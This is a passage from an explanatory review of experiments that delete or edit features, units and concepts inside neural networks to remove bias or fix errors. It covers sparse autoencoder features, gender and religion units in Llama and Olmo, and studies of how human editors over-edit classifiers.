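A feature can pass this test even if deleting it has no effect. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) studied tiny artificial networks whose true concepts are known. When such a network has more concepts than units, it may store two of them in opposite directions, v and −v. The usual comparison ignores the sign, so a feature with direction v matches both concepts perfectly. But the feature is active only for the first concept. For the second, its strength is zero, so deleting it subtracts 0 × v and changes nothing.

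In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 features that matched a concept were inert in this sense, and in a deliberately poor one 17 of 22 were. Bal then tried 83 concepts on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Only seven had a closely matching feature, and one of those features was inert. These numbers are too small to estimate how common the problem is in real models, but anyone can check for it by measuring a feature's strength on texts that contain the concept.

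### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

A feature may also be active, carry exactly the information its label describes, and still have little influence on the output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They instructed the model to answer deceptively and asked it whether factual statements were true or false. A probe can read from the model's activations whether a statement is true, and they tested whether the features the probe relies on also determine the model's answers.

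They ranked 16,384 sparse features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe, and separately by how much a small change in its strength would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common. They then deleted equal-sized groups of features and counted how many answers changed.

| Features deleted | Answers that changed |
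|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13% (16 features) to 27% (54 features) |
| High only in the probe's ranking | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

The model always gave a valid answer, so the deletions had not simply broken it. The gap was smaller in a repeat with separate data for ranking and testing. There, deleting the shared features changed 12.2% of answers, and deleting the probe's own features changed 8.5%.

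Deleting the features that ranked high only for the probe changed the probe's reading about five times as much as deleting the shared features did. An editor who used the probe to check the edit would therefore have preferred the deletion that changed the model's behaviour less.

Even the influential features had effects that didn't match a label such as "truth". In one test on 800 statements, 90 answers changed, and 86 of them went from "True" to "False". The model became more likely to answer "False", not more honest or more deceptive. Programs chose all the features in this experiment, so it doesn't measure human judgement, but it shows why an editor has to test a deletion on the model's outputs.

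### A new seed gives different features

Training an autoencoder starts from random values set by a number called the seed, and a different seed produces a different set of features. An editor may therefore be unable to reuse a list of deletions after replacing the autoencoder, or to use a list that a colleague made with a different one.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested how well single deletions transfer, using networks that process images. In each of three settings, Li trained five autoencoders on the same layer from different seeds and paired every sampled feature with the one in each other autoencoder whose direction fitted best. Li then deleted a feature and, separately, its partner, and compared the changes δ and δ′ in the network's output:

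error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖², summed over the test images

A deletion counts as carrying over if the error is at most 0.25, so a partner whose deletion has the right effect at half the size would just pass. In the three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. No pairs passed when Li shuffled them or used an autoencoder with random directions, so chance does not explain the matches. But only 8%, 33% and 58% of features had a matching deletion in all four other autoencoders.

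Direction alone is a weak guide here too. At the layer where the editor makes the deletion, the error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the similarity of the two directions, ρ is the similarity of the features' strengths across the image, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If r is 1 and both similarities are 0.9, which sounds close, the error is 0.38 and the pair fails. If both are 0.95, the error is 0.20 and it passes. Li found that this cheap calculation predicted the outcome at the network's output for about 99% of pairs, which makes it a practical way to screen a list of deletions before using it with a new autoencoder.

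Nobody knows how far these percentages apply to language models. A deletion may also be sound even if it fails to carry over to a second autoencoder. Two autoencoders may divide the same information about gender among their features in different ways, and deleting 55 features from each could then have nearly the same effect even if few of them match one to one. In Li's tests, a weighted mixture of all the second autoencoder's features reproduced few additional deletions, which gives this idea only slight support. Repeating SHIFT with autoencoders trained from several seeds would settle the matter for the biographies, but nobody appears to have done so.

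### Hazards in medical triage

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested named components on a task where an error could injure someone. Their language model, Steerling-8B, passes its computation through a layer of 33,732 medical concepts. These concepts had names from the start, unlike sparse features from an autoencoder. A physician wrote 132 cases that contained a hazard, such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. The model detected 47 of the hazards and missed 85.

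For each case, the researchers set the 20 concepts most associated with that type of hazard to zero. If the concepts did what their names suggest, this should have eliminated many more correct detections than suppressing random concepts.

| Concepts suppressed | Correct detections lost (of 47) | Missed hazards now detected (of 85) | Total detected (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47 |
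| Hazard concepts | 25 (53.2%) | 17 (20.0%) | 39 |
| Random concepts | 29 (61.7%) | 26 (30.6%) | 44 |

It did not, and the difference between the two kinds of concept was far from significant (p = 0.84). Basu and colleagues attribute this to the concept layer contributing almost nothing to the model's answers, since 99.92% of concept activations were below 0.01, so setting parts of it to zero had little effect.

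That explanation makes the high rate of lost detections puzzling, but chance may account for much of it. In the baseline settings, the model chose its words partly at random. If it also did so in the edited runs, a tiny change could lead to a completely different answer. A model that answered every case afresh, with a 36% chance of recognising each hazard, would lose 64% of its earlier detections and detect 36% of the hazards it had missed. The results for random concepts are close to those rates. Basu and colleagues don't list a second run of the unedited model, which would have measured this variation. The experiment is good evidence that these concepts' names don't predict their effects, but the 53.2% shouldn't count as damage from deletion.

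Basu and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder for another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They amplified the top 20 instead of deleting them, and no detections changed. This result is weak evidence about deletion with a well-trained, properly sparse autoencoder, because they trained theirs on text from only 400 cases and about 1,455 of its features were active at each token.

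A probe on Qwen's activations distinguished hazardous cases from harmless ones with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model flagged only 45% of the hazards, or 73% when the researchers counted its answers less strictly. They interpret the gap as information that the model encodes but doesn't use in its answers. But the probe may have relied partly on where the cases came from. A single physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients' records, so a probe that detected only a case's source would score 0.83.

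## Why does removing a biased unit damage other abilities?

Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of computing power, so many attempts to make language models fairer still rely on deleting ordinary units. In the studies below, an algorithm chose the units, so any harm came from the deletion itself or from the selection rule, not from a person misreading a word cloud or a label.

Two mechanisms explain most of the damage. One unit can serve several functions, so deleting it removes useful behaviour along with the bias. Other units can also compensate for a missing one, so the effect of a deletion may not appear until more units are deleted.

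### One unit, two uses of gender

Some English words, such as "sister", have a gender by definition, so a model that refers to a sister as "he" has made a mistake. Other words, such as "nurse", are linked to a gender only by stereotype. Veloso and Schütze (2026) call these two kinds of link factual and stereotypical gender in *GKnow*.

Suppose a language model uses a score to choose between "she" and "he", with the probability of "she" equal to 1/(1 + e^(−score)). One unit adds 2 to the score after "the sister" and 1 after "the nurse". The rest of the network adds 0.5 after "the sister" and nothing after "the nurse".

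| Subject | Probability of "she" | With the unit deleted |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| The sister | 0.92 | 0.62 |

Deleting this unit would remove the bias in sentences about nurses but damage the network's handling of sentences about sisters. An editor who deleted it because it responded to "nurse" would test sentences about nurses, have no reason to test sentences about sisters, and so miss the damage.

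Veloso and Schütze looked for this effect in two open language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. They wrote prompts such as "The sister is nice, isn't" and "The nurse is nice, isn't", and estimated how much each unit contributed to the stereotyped answers. They then set to zero the 10 or 50 units that contributed most, and compared the probabilities that the next word would be of the expected gender, of the opposite gender or neutral ("they" or "person"). The table shows the averages for Llama.

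| Prompts | Next word | Unedited (%) | 10 units deleted (%) | 50 units deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | Expected gender | 67.7 | 63.6 | 47.0 |
| Stereotypical | Opposite gender | 28.9 | 26.4 | 23.8 |
| Stereotypical | Neutral | 3.4 | 10.0 | 29.2 |
| Factual | Expected gender | 91.5 | 90.1 | 79.9 |
| Factual | Opposite gender | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.4 |
| Factual | Neutral | 1.3 | 2.0 | 7.8 |

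Deleting 50 units lowered the probability of the stereotyped answer by 21 points and that of the factually correct answer by 12. Most of the probability lost on stereotypical prompts went to neutral words. Among gendered answers, the stereotyped share fell from 70% to 66%, while the correct share on factual prompts fell from 93% to 87%. The deletion made Llama less likely to mention gender, but when it did, its stereotypes were almost as strong as before and its factual errors were more common.

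A neutral word is often the best answer for a prompt about a nurse, so the edit had some benefit. However, the unedited model favoured the correct gender on every factual prompt, while the edited model favoured the opposite gender on 5.5% of them and a neutral word on another 4.9%.

Two control experiments support the explanation that the model uses the same units for stereotypes and for factual gender. Deleting 50 random units had no measurable effect. Deleting 50 units that ranked highly only for stereotypical prompts raised the probability of the stereotyped answer by 0.3 points. The units whose deletion weakened the stereotype were therefore mostly ones the model also used for factual gender.

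Setting the units to their average values repaired the toy classifier of nurses and surgeons but did not solve the problem in Llama or Olmo. In Llama, it reduced both the benefit and the harm. In Olmo, replacing 50 units lowered the probability of the stereotyped answer from 63.7% to 49.8%, but it lowered the probability of the factually correct answer much more, from 90.1% to 57.5%.

Deleting units also damaged grammar. Veloso and Schütze deleted five units from Olmo and counted the parts of speech among its ten most likely next words on stereotypical pronoun prompts. The word after "isn't" in the prompts above should be a pronoun, but personal pronouns fell from 308 to 130 and base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344.

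A person inspecting the units would have had little warning of this damage. One Olmo unit raises the probability of "spokesman", "handsome" and "Brothers" and lowers that of "she", "her" and "woman". Most editors would probably remove it after seeing those words, but it was among the important units for four factual tasks as well as one stereotypical task. It poses the same difficulty as the features in *FIND* that responded to phrases that were both abusive and gendered.

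### What a bias benchmark can hide

StereoSet, a widely used benchmark, tests whether a model prefers a stereotyped, anti-stereotyped or unrelated ending to a sentence. Llama preferred the stereotyped ending in 65% of 104 sentences before 50 units were deleted and in 61% afterwards. The underlying change in probabilities was not statistically significant. StereoSet has no questions that reveal the loss of factual gender, so a researcher who used only this benchmark would judge the edit harmless at worst.

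DiFair, another benchmark, includes sentences with a cue that settles the gender and sentences without one. It measures the gap between the probabilities a model gives to masculine and feminine words. A good edit would shrink the gap only in sentences without a cue. Deleting ten units from Llama reduced the gap from 6.5 to 5.8 points in those sentences, which was not a significant change, and from 45.6 to 40.3 points in sentences with a cue. Veloso and Schütze conclude that deleting units is an unreliable way to remove bias, and that benchmarks should measure factual gender as well.

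### When a deletion seems to do nothing

Suppose two units each add 3 to a score, and the model gives a biased answer when the total exceeds 2. Deleting either unit leaves a score of 3, so the answer stays biased unless both are deleted. An editor who tests the units one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

Prototypes can compensate for one another in this way once the final layer's weights adjust. In a language model, this can happen without retraining, either because several units already supply the same information or because later layers respond differently to the altered activations.

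Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, report what looks like an example. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "The [Christian/Muslim] was applying for the job. The interviewer thought", and gave each unit the score

bias score = average over pairs of |mean activation on prompt 1 − mean activation on prompt 2|

In Llama-3.2-1B, one unit reacted to religion more than any other, scoring 32% above the next. If that unit stored a religious stereotype, deleting it should have noticeably changed the model's behaviour.

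They tested this on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. In the ambiguous questions, the text doesn't give the answer, so the model should choose "unknown". In the rest, the text gives the answer. BBQ's bias score is positive when the model's answers lean towards stereotypes. Deleting the top unit raised this score from 1.70% to 1.82% on ambiguous questions and lowered it from 1.75% to 1.68% on the rest. Five of nine sample texts that the model wrote were identical to the originals.

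Martra and colleagues conclude that the rest of the network compensates for the missing unit. But this unit is in the model's last layer, so no later layer could respond to its absence. If other units compensated, they must already have supplied much the same information. The unit may also have had little influence, because its score measures how strongly it reacts to a changed word, not how much it affects the output.

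The overall BBQ score also doesn't show the whole effect. On questions about religion, deleting the unit lowered the score from 5.33% to 5.00% when the text was ambiguous but raised it from 3.74% to 4.76% when the text was unambiguous.

### Units that hold a bias back

Martra and colleagues call such units "regulators" of how the model treats demographic groups, rather than places where it stores stereotypes. Some push the output towards a stereotype and others push against it. The score doesn't measure the direction, so the top-scoring units include both kinds.

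Suppose one unit adds 3 towards a stereotype and another subtracts 2, for a total bias of +1. Both react strongly when "Christian" is changed to "Muslim", so an editor who judges units by their reactions would reject both. Deleting both would remove the bias, but deleting only the first would reverse it to −2, and deleting only the second would triple it to +3.

The results for religion are as erratic as this account predicts:

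| Model | Units deleted | Bias, ambiguous questions (%) | Bias, other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33 | 3.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.00 | 4.76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67 | 4.63 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67 | 6.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67 | 4.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50 | −1.67 |

Some of these changes may be noise. The percentages are consistent with a set of 600 ambiguous questions. If so, the improvement from 5.33% to 3.67% is a net change of about ten answers, and Martra and colleagues give no margins of error. The effect of deleting 20 units from the larger model is less likely to be noise, because it changed about 27 answers on the ambiguous questions and reversed the direction of the bias on the others.

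After the researchers deleted the five units that reacted most to race, some generated texts also became less hostile and others more hostile. In a story about a police officer approaching a Black man, the officer now threatened to search him instead of threatening to shoot. A story about a Latino family moving house became more hostile, with neighbours who "started to hate them".

Four edits to the smaller Llama model hardly changed its general abilities. On five tests of language, knowledge and reasoning, the edited versions kept 99.5% of the original performance on average and 97.9% in the worst case. Martra and colleagues infer that the model handles demographic groups and general tasks in largely separate places. These results don't contradict the findings on factual gender, because the tests didn't measure it and the edits to the Llama models targeted religion, age and race.

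However, deleting units linked to one kind of bias did affect another. In Salamandra-2B, a model with a lot of Spanish in its training data, answers to ambiguous questions about religion leaned against stereotypes before any deletion, with a bias score of −9.7%. Deleting the five units that reacted most to age moved this score to −14.8%, while deleting 20 moved it to −7.9%.

### Suppressing units only in some contexts

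If a unit is harmful in one conversation and useful in the next, an editor could suppress it only when needed. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs*, developed such a method after testing permanent deletion in multi-turn conversations. They used other language models to rate replies for bias, estimated which units contributed to the bias and compared ways of suppressing them.

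The paper reports that permanent deletion gave the largest immediate reduction in bias but made replies shorter, vaguer and off-topic, even when the user's message was neutral. On scales from 0 to 1, the replies scored 0.61 for knowledge, 0.65 for coherence and 0.60 for faithfulness to the facts. With context-dependent masking, the scores were 0.93, 0.90 and 0.88. The comparison leaves out the unedited model, so it doesn't show how much permanent deletion lowered these scores.

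Masking multiplies the activation of each suspect unit by a gate between 0 and 1. The gate depends on S, the bias in the current turn, and C, a measure of how far bias persists from earlier turns:

gate = σ(αS + βC), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

As printed, this formula does the opposite of what Nadeem and colleagues describe. With their settings of α = 1 and β = 0.8, the gate is 0.50 when S and C are both 0 and 0.86 when both are 1, so it would suppress the units most when there was no bias. A minus sign is probably missing. Adding it would make the gate fall from 0.50 to 0.14 as bias rose, but the units would still run at half strength in a harmless conversation.

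The claim that permanent deletion reduced bias the most also conflicts with the paper's main results. For the language model Mistral-7B, the share of biased replies averaged 44% over six kinds of dialogue. It fell to 33% with permanent deletion and to 23% with masking. Permanent deletion may have had the advantage only in the first turns. However, masking raised the share from 22.5% to 29.4% on the kind of dialogue designed to trick the model into biased replies.

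### Deletions that work

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result with Bias-Invariant Subnetwork Extraction (BISE), which searches for a less biased network inside a biased one. BISE gives each unit a switch and trains only the switches, leaving every weight unchanged. One of the paper's image classifiers has 11.2 million weights but only 3,840 switches.

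The training loss has two parts:

loss = reweighted classification error + γ × information about the confound

A second classifier estimates the information term by predicting the confound from the feature vector. As in CBDebug, the reweighting makes rare combinations count as much as common ones.

The table shows accuracy on balanced test data, except for the toxic comments, where it shows worst-group accuracy. Fine-tuning retrains the remaining weights with the same reweighting.

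| Task | Confound | Unedited (%) | Units deleted (%) | Deleted and fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Colour, fits 99% of images | 88.9 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| Digits | Colour, fits 99.9% of images | 10.0 | 15.7 | 60.5 |
| Digits | Two colours at once | 58.2 | 60.3 | 70.6 |
| Blond or dark hair | Gender | 76.5 | 89.7 | 91.8 |
| Toxic comments | Mention of an identity | 59.6 | 80.4 | 81.0 |

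Deleting units can also work on text. In BERT, a language model used to classify toxic comments, deletion alone matched the 80.4% achieved by Group DRO, an established method that trains the whole network to do well on its worst group. In the digit classifier, deleting units at random or by the size of their weights never beat the unedited network.

However, the result on comments depends heavily on validation data, which De Moura Matos and colleagues used to choose the best set of switches found during training. When they used the final set instead, worst-group accuracy was only 67.9%. This choice made no difference on hair colour.

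Deletion alone also helped little when the confound was very strong or when there were two confounds. In the digits with two colours, accuracy rose from 30% to 45% on images where only the left-hand colour was unusual, but fell from 97% to 89% on images where only the right-hand colour was unusual. Accuracy stayed below 8% on images where both colours were unusual. If a network has learned almost nothing except the confound, it may not contain a better network that deletion could uncover.

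BISE also leaves some information about the confound in the network. A classifier trained to read the background colour from the digit network's features was 97.6% accurate before the edit and still 82.1% accurate afterwards.

The loss of accuracy on ordinary data is less clear, because the tests focus on balanced data and the worst group. In the two-colour test, accuracy stayed at 100% on images that fit both patterns. For toxic comments, accuracy could still fall elsewhere even if it improves for the worst group.

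### Changing weights instead of deleting units

A repair can also change a unit's weights without deleting the unit. In the example of the sister and the nurse, the ideal edit would stop the unit from responding to "nurse" but keep its response to "sister". Deleting the unit would remove both responses, but changing the weights that feed into it might remove only the first.

*FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of repair for classifiers. It searches for the weights that contribute most to unequal treatment, using their effect on the output and the slope of the loss. It then adjusts those weights using a separate set of examples labelled with a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. Setting a weight to zero is one possible adjustment, so the best repair can't do worse on those examples than the best deletion of the same weights. But the extra freedom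 also means the repair can fit accidental patterns in those examples.

Openja and colleagues tested FairFLRep on four collections of face photographs and four sets of tabular data, including criminal records and incomes. Two of their measures compare how often each group receives the positive answer, one as a difference and the other as a ratio. The others compare error rates, as FPED and FNED do. They report that FairFLRep improved fairness more consistently than earlier repair methods while preserving accuracy. It worked best when both the search and the repair accounted for fairness.

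### What separates success from failure

Deleting less of a network does not necessarily do less damage. BISE removed 26% of the units it could switch off in BERT and 68% of the parameters in the hair-colour classifier, and both models did better on the groups that the confound had harmed. Martra and colleagues deleted at most 0.03% of the units in Llama-3.2-1B and got erratic results. The size of the deletion matters more within a single method. For example, deleting 50 gender units did far more harm than deleting ten.

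How the algorithm selected the units probably matters more. BISE trains all its switches together, so the loss reflects how units duplicate or oppose each other. The loss also rises if the remaining units can no longer do the task. The language model studies ranked each unit separately by its reaction to a word or its contribution to a biased answer, much as a person inspecting the units one at a time would.

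The evidence about layers is weaker. Martra and colleagues found the strongest reactions to demographic words in the last layer of all three models, and Nadeem and colleagues mostly masked units in the last 40% of layers. BISE could delete units throughout most of the network. But none of these studies varied the layer while keeping everything else the same, so it is hard to say how much the layer matters.

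Retraining helped BISE most where deletion alone had failed, raising accuracy from 15.7% to 60.5% on the digits with the strongest confound. Part of that gain may come from the reweighted data, since De Moura Matos and colleagues don't report the same fine-tuning on the unedited network. None of the three studies of text-generating models included retraining after deletion. A short round might have restored some of Llama's ability to handle factual gender.

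Knowing the groups helps, but predicted labels can be enough. De Moura Matos and colleagues also ran BISE without labels for the confound. They trained a second hair-colour classifier for a single pass through the data, assuming it would learn the confound first, and used its predictions as the missing labels. Accuracy after deletion was 87.5%, compared with 89.7% using the true labels. This method worked for one strong confound but would be less reliable if several overlapped.

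The tasks also differ in how much gender information they require. A hair-colour classifier needs none, so removing too much of it does little harm. A language model needs it to refer to a sister as "she", so a deletion that removes all gender information is a failure even if it also removes every stereotype.

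## How can a series of sensible edits make a model worse?

A person usually makes one edit, looks at the result and then decides on the next, whereas an algorithm that ranks units can delete fifty of them at once. Over-editing happens when the final model is worse than the original, even though each decision may have been reasonable given what the editor could see.

An editor may trust a change in score that happened by chance, judge a component from a handful of examples, or remove valid evidence because it looks odd. Some editors are mistaken or hostile. A component may look dispensable when the model needs it, like the prototype that Proto-RSet would not delete from the skin lesion classifier. An editor who checks only average performance may miss that performance on a whole class has collapsed, as it did for beds in Bénard and colleagues' linear model.

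A handful of examples is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an editor looks at five randomly chosen matches of a prototype, and all five show only background. The prototype could still respond to the bird in 45% of its matches. At that rate, five random matches would all show only background about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). Most tools show the strongest matches instead of random ones, and the weaker matches, which also affect predictions, may look different.

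### How a useless deletion can seem to help

Suppose an editor tests deletions on 400 validation images. Each deletion changes the predictions for 20 images, and each change is equally likely to correct an error or cause one. On average, these deletions don't change accuracy. But the difference between corrections and new errors has a standard deviation of √20 ≈ 4.5 images, so chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points.

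If the editor tries 30 such deletions separately and picks the one with the best score, that deletion will appear to raise the score by about 2.3 points, because the highest of 30 draws from a normal distribution lies about two standard deviations above the mean. Its expected gain on new images is zero.

Editing in sequence can inflate the score further. Suppose the editor keeps a deletion whenever the score rises and undoes it otherwise. Each attempt then adds 0.44 points on average, so ten attempts add 4.4 points without improving the model, provided that the changes remain equally likely to help or harm.

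Small groups are even harder to monitor. In a group of 40 images, the same rate of change affects two predictions, and the standard deviation is √2/40, or 3.5 points. A harmless deletion will appear to lower this group's accuracy by 5 points a quarter of the time. The group would need 500 images to reduce the standard deviation to 1 point.

Average accuracy can't replace accuracy for each group. If the edited model got every image wrong in a group that makes up 2% of the data, average accuracy would fall by at most 2 points, and the apparent gain from picking whichever of 30 deletions scored highest by chance would hide that drop.

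### Twenty-five practitioners and 56 words

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, observed a false gain of this kind with real editors. They asked 25 people with some training in machine learning to improve classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. Each person worked on a separate random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) trained on 400 reviews, with about 6,460 words and short phrases as features.

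Participants judged the 56 most informative words one at a time. For each word, they saw ten examples of its use and the classifier's F1 score with and without it, measured on 100 development reviews. If they called the word irrelevant, the system deleted it and retrained the classifier before showing the next one. Participants deleted 28.3 words on average.

| Reviews | F1 before editing | F1 after editing |
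|---|---|---|
| 100 development reviews, scores visible | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| 2,500 test reviews, scores hidden | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The development score rose by 4 points, but the test score fell by an average of 1.1. Wu and colleagues report that the fall was not statistically significant, but their figures leave some doubt. With a standard deviation of 1.9 points among 25 people, the 95% interval for the change is roughly −1.8 to −0.4 points, which excludes zero. Either way, participants spent an average of 17 minutes on edits that did not improve the test score.

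The scores they saw were very noisy. Deleting a single word out of thousands moved the development score up or down by more than 4 points on average. Most of that movement was probably chance, because the development set was small and training a random forest is partly random.

However, the participants did not simply follow the scores. The scores supported deleting 25.8 of the 56 words, and the participants deleted 14.2 of these, compared with about 13 if they had ignored the scores. In a questionnaire, they rated the importance of their own knowledge of a word's tone at 4.24 out of 5 and that of the score at 1.96.

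An earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues separated the two influences by showing 100 crowd workers invented scores. The strength of a word's positive or negative tone influenced the workers' decisions about three times as much as the score did. Relying on tone is risky, because a word can be useful evidence without an obvious tone. "Oscar", for example, is neutral in the researchers' sentiment dictionary but can be highly positive in a film review.

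Some participants did improve their classifiers on the test reviews, but the researchers could not find what distinguished these participants from the others. Even their scores rose and fell as they edited, so stopping a few words earlier or later could have changed the result.

### Simulated editors

Wu and colleagues ran 97,200 simulations to find out whether the result depended on the task or the classifier. The simulated editors worked on film reviews, tweets and emails, with three kinds of classifier and between 500 and 5,000 examples for training and development. Some accepted edits based on the development score, some based on the words' tone, and some based on the mixture of the two that described the practitioners. Each editor stopped after rejecting 1,000 changes in a row.

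The simulated editors used three strategies: deleting features, replacing a word with longer phrases that contained it, and fixing the worst misclassified documents one by one. The researchers had expected replacement to do best, because "destroy the movie" and "destroy terrorism" are clearer than "destroy" alone. None of the strategies or rules for accepting edits had a significant effect on average.

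Editing helped slightly with 500 examples but hurt slightly with 5,000. It also helped when the researchers restricted the classifiers so heavily that they performed badly, but the edited versions were still worse than ordinary, unedited classifiers. These results suggest that editing features is most useful when a model has learned little from its data, but then labelling more examples may be a better use of the editor's time.

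### Does judging whole components avoid the problem?

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues cite this research as a reason to let people judge learned features. They warn that many corrections to individual predictions could add up to a worse model, and argue that *FIND* helps to avoid this because its users judge features with the whole model in mind.

This only partly answers the objection. Deleting a word changed the classifier for every review, just as disabling a feature does in *FIND*, so the 25 practitioners were not correcting individual predictions either. Their decisions were "local" because they considered one feature at a time, using the current model's score. Only one of the simulated strategies started from individual documents, and it did no worse than the others.

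A more important difference is probably that *FIND*'s crowd workers saw no scores and the researchers collected all the judgements before disabling anything. This meant nobody could choose edits based on chance improvements in the scores. Each word cloud also summarises many phrases, which gives a worker more evidence than a single word.

The other causes of over-editing remain in *FIND*. Workers saw one word cloud at a time and could not see how features overlapped. Their deletions made the abuse detector more biased. The paper doesn't compare judging components with judging words, or editing with and without visible scores, so its claim to avoid over-editing is untested.

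It is also uncertain how far Wu and colleagues' results apply to neural networks, because they used simple classifiers and warn that other tasks may give different results. One of 30 learned features has much more influence than one of 6,460 words and phrases, so deleting a learned feature could do more good or more harm.

### Using the same data twice

An editor who sees a model's estimates before giving an opinion may feed the same evidence into the model twice. Suppose an editor sees a model's estimate that a word is useful and agrees with it. If the model treats this agreement as independent evidence, it becomes more confident although nobody has added any information. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) tested a correction for this in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*.

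Their model predicted the star ratings of kitchen products from 824 words and phrases, with only 500 training reviews. They recruited 48 students and researchers and kept the answers of 45. These 45 used sliders to give the probability that each of 70 keywords was relevant. The sliders started at zero for 23 participants and at the model's estimates for the other 22.

The correction assumes that users combine the estimate they see with their own knowledge according to Bayes' rule. Their own contribution is then

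evidence from the user = (odds in the user's answer) / (odds in the estimate shown)

For the keyword "buy this", the model's estimate was 0.70, and users who saw the estimates gave 0.77 on average. The odds are 0.70/0.30 = 2.33 and 0.77/0.23 = 3.35, so the users raised the odds by a factor of only 1.43. Treating 0.77 as independent evidence would raise the model's probability to 0.89. With the correction, the probability becomes 0.77, matching the users' average estimate.

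Without feedback, the average squared error on test reviews was 1.835. It fell to 1.749 with answers from users who had not seen the estimates, and to 1.744 with answers from users who had. When Daee and colleagues corrected the answers of the users who had seen the estimates, the error fell to 1.705, and the predictions improved for all 22 users.

The correction may also have removed some genuine agreement. Answers from participants who had never seen the estimates still correlated with them at 0.33, but the corrected answers had a correlation of about zero. Some of the gain may therefore come from giving the feedback less weight overall. The experiment also covered only one round of feedback on a linear model, whereas someone editing a network's components may go through many rounds.

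Even without the correction, these users improved the model, unlike the practitioners who deleted words from film reviews. These users gave probabilities instead of deleting anything outright, so a doubtful opinion had a smaller effect. Their training set was also small for the number of features, and Wu and colleagues' simulations found some benefit from editing when training sets were small.

### Editing a model to match one's own beliefs

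Miettinen warns in *Interactive Data Mining Considered Harmful (If Done Wrong)* that users of interactive tools tend to steer towards the results they expect. A surprising but valid pattern can look like noise at first, so an editor may remove it instead of learning from it.

A recent experiment shows how much accuracy people can lose in this way. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) let people edit small neural networks with a tool that translated each network into a tree of decision rules, such as thresholds for age or cholesterol, and turned the edited tree back into a network. The networks predicted income, house prices and heart disease. For each task, the researchers split the data into two differing parts, trained the original network on one and derived a guideline rule from the other. They showed participants this rule as background knowledge.

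Of the 43 participants, 15 could only read the network's rules, 14 could write their own, and the other 14 could write rules and ask the tool to adjust the thresholds or structure of those rules.

| Version | Accuracy, original data (%) | Accuracy, guideline data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | 78.9 | 49.5 |
| Manual editing | 59.8 | 71.4 |
| Editing with automatic suggestions | 69.9 | 75.7 |

Manual editing lowered accuracy on the original data by 19 percentage points. Whether this counts as over-editing depends on where the model will be used. The edits badly damaged the model if future cases resemble the original data, but improved it if they resemble the guideline data, although the overall effect of model version on accuracy on the guideline data was not statistically significant.

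Participants would have had trouble noticing such damage from their own impressions. Those who edited the rules rated their understanding of the resulting model higher than those who only read the rules, and they also predicted its answers better. One said of the edited model, "It's like the AI 'thinks' how I do." In a preliminary study with 14 people, most preferred their own rules to more accurate ones, and one said that "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic".

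Automatic suggestions recovered about half of the lost accuracy and cut editing time from 7.2 to 3.4 minutes, but participants accepted 90% of the suggested changes. Chen, Bai and colleagues warn that users may be overconfident in their own rules or rely too much on the tool's suggestions. The suggestions are meant to guard against overconfidence but may encourage overreliance.

### Mistaken and hostile editors

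Some people's feedback does more harm than good. In the first loan study by Taka and colleagues, about a quarter of the participants made acceptance rates for men and women less equal in their own copy of the model. Most of these participants also made the rates less equal by age and marital status. They may have had a different idea of fairness. The researchers describe how to recognise such editors and what to do with their feedback as an open question.

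Asking several people helps only if most of them are right. If nine people vote on a component, each has a 70% chance of judging it correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. If a shared misconception lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is right only 27% of the time, which is worse than asking one person. Something like this may have happened when most workers in *FIND* kept the abuse detector's mixed features.

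The same threshold of one half appears in theoretical work. *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe, 2017) studies an algorithm that proposes a model, which the user either accepts or corrects by pointing out a specific mistake. The feedback is correct with a probability above one half, and an adversary may choose the wrong answers. The algorithm can still find the right model efficiently if the possible models form a network in which every correct answer lies on a shortest path from the proposed model to the right one. It is hard to see how to guarantee this when deletions affect one another.

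In *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, Sabato (2022) considers teachers who explain which feature distinguishes two examples but sometimes break the rules. With earlier algorithms, mistakes could grow with the square of the number of these exceptions. Sabato's bound on mistakes grows only in proportion to that number. Both papers prove what an algorithm can achieve under stated assumptions, and neither tests people who edit neural networks.

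### Giving feedback lowers trust

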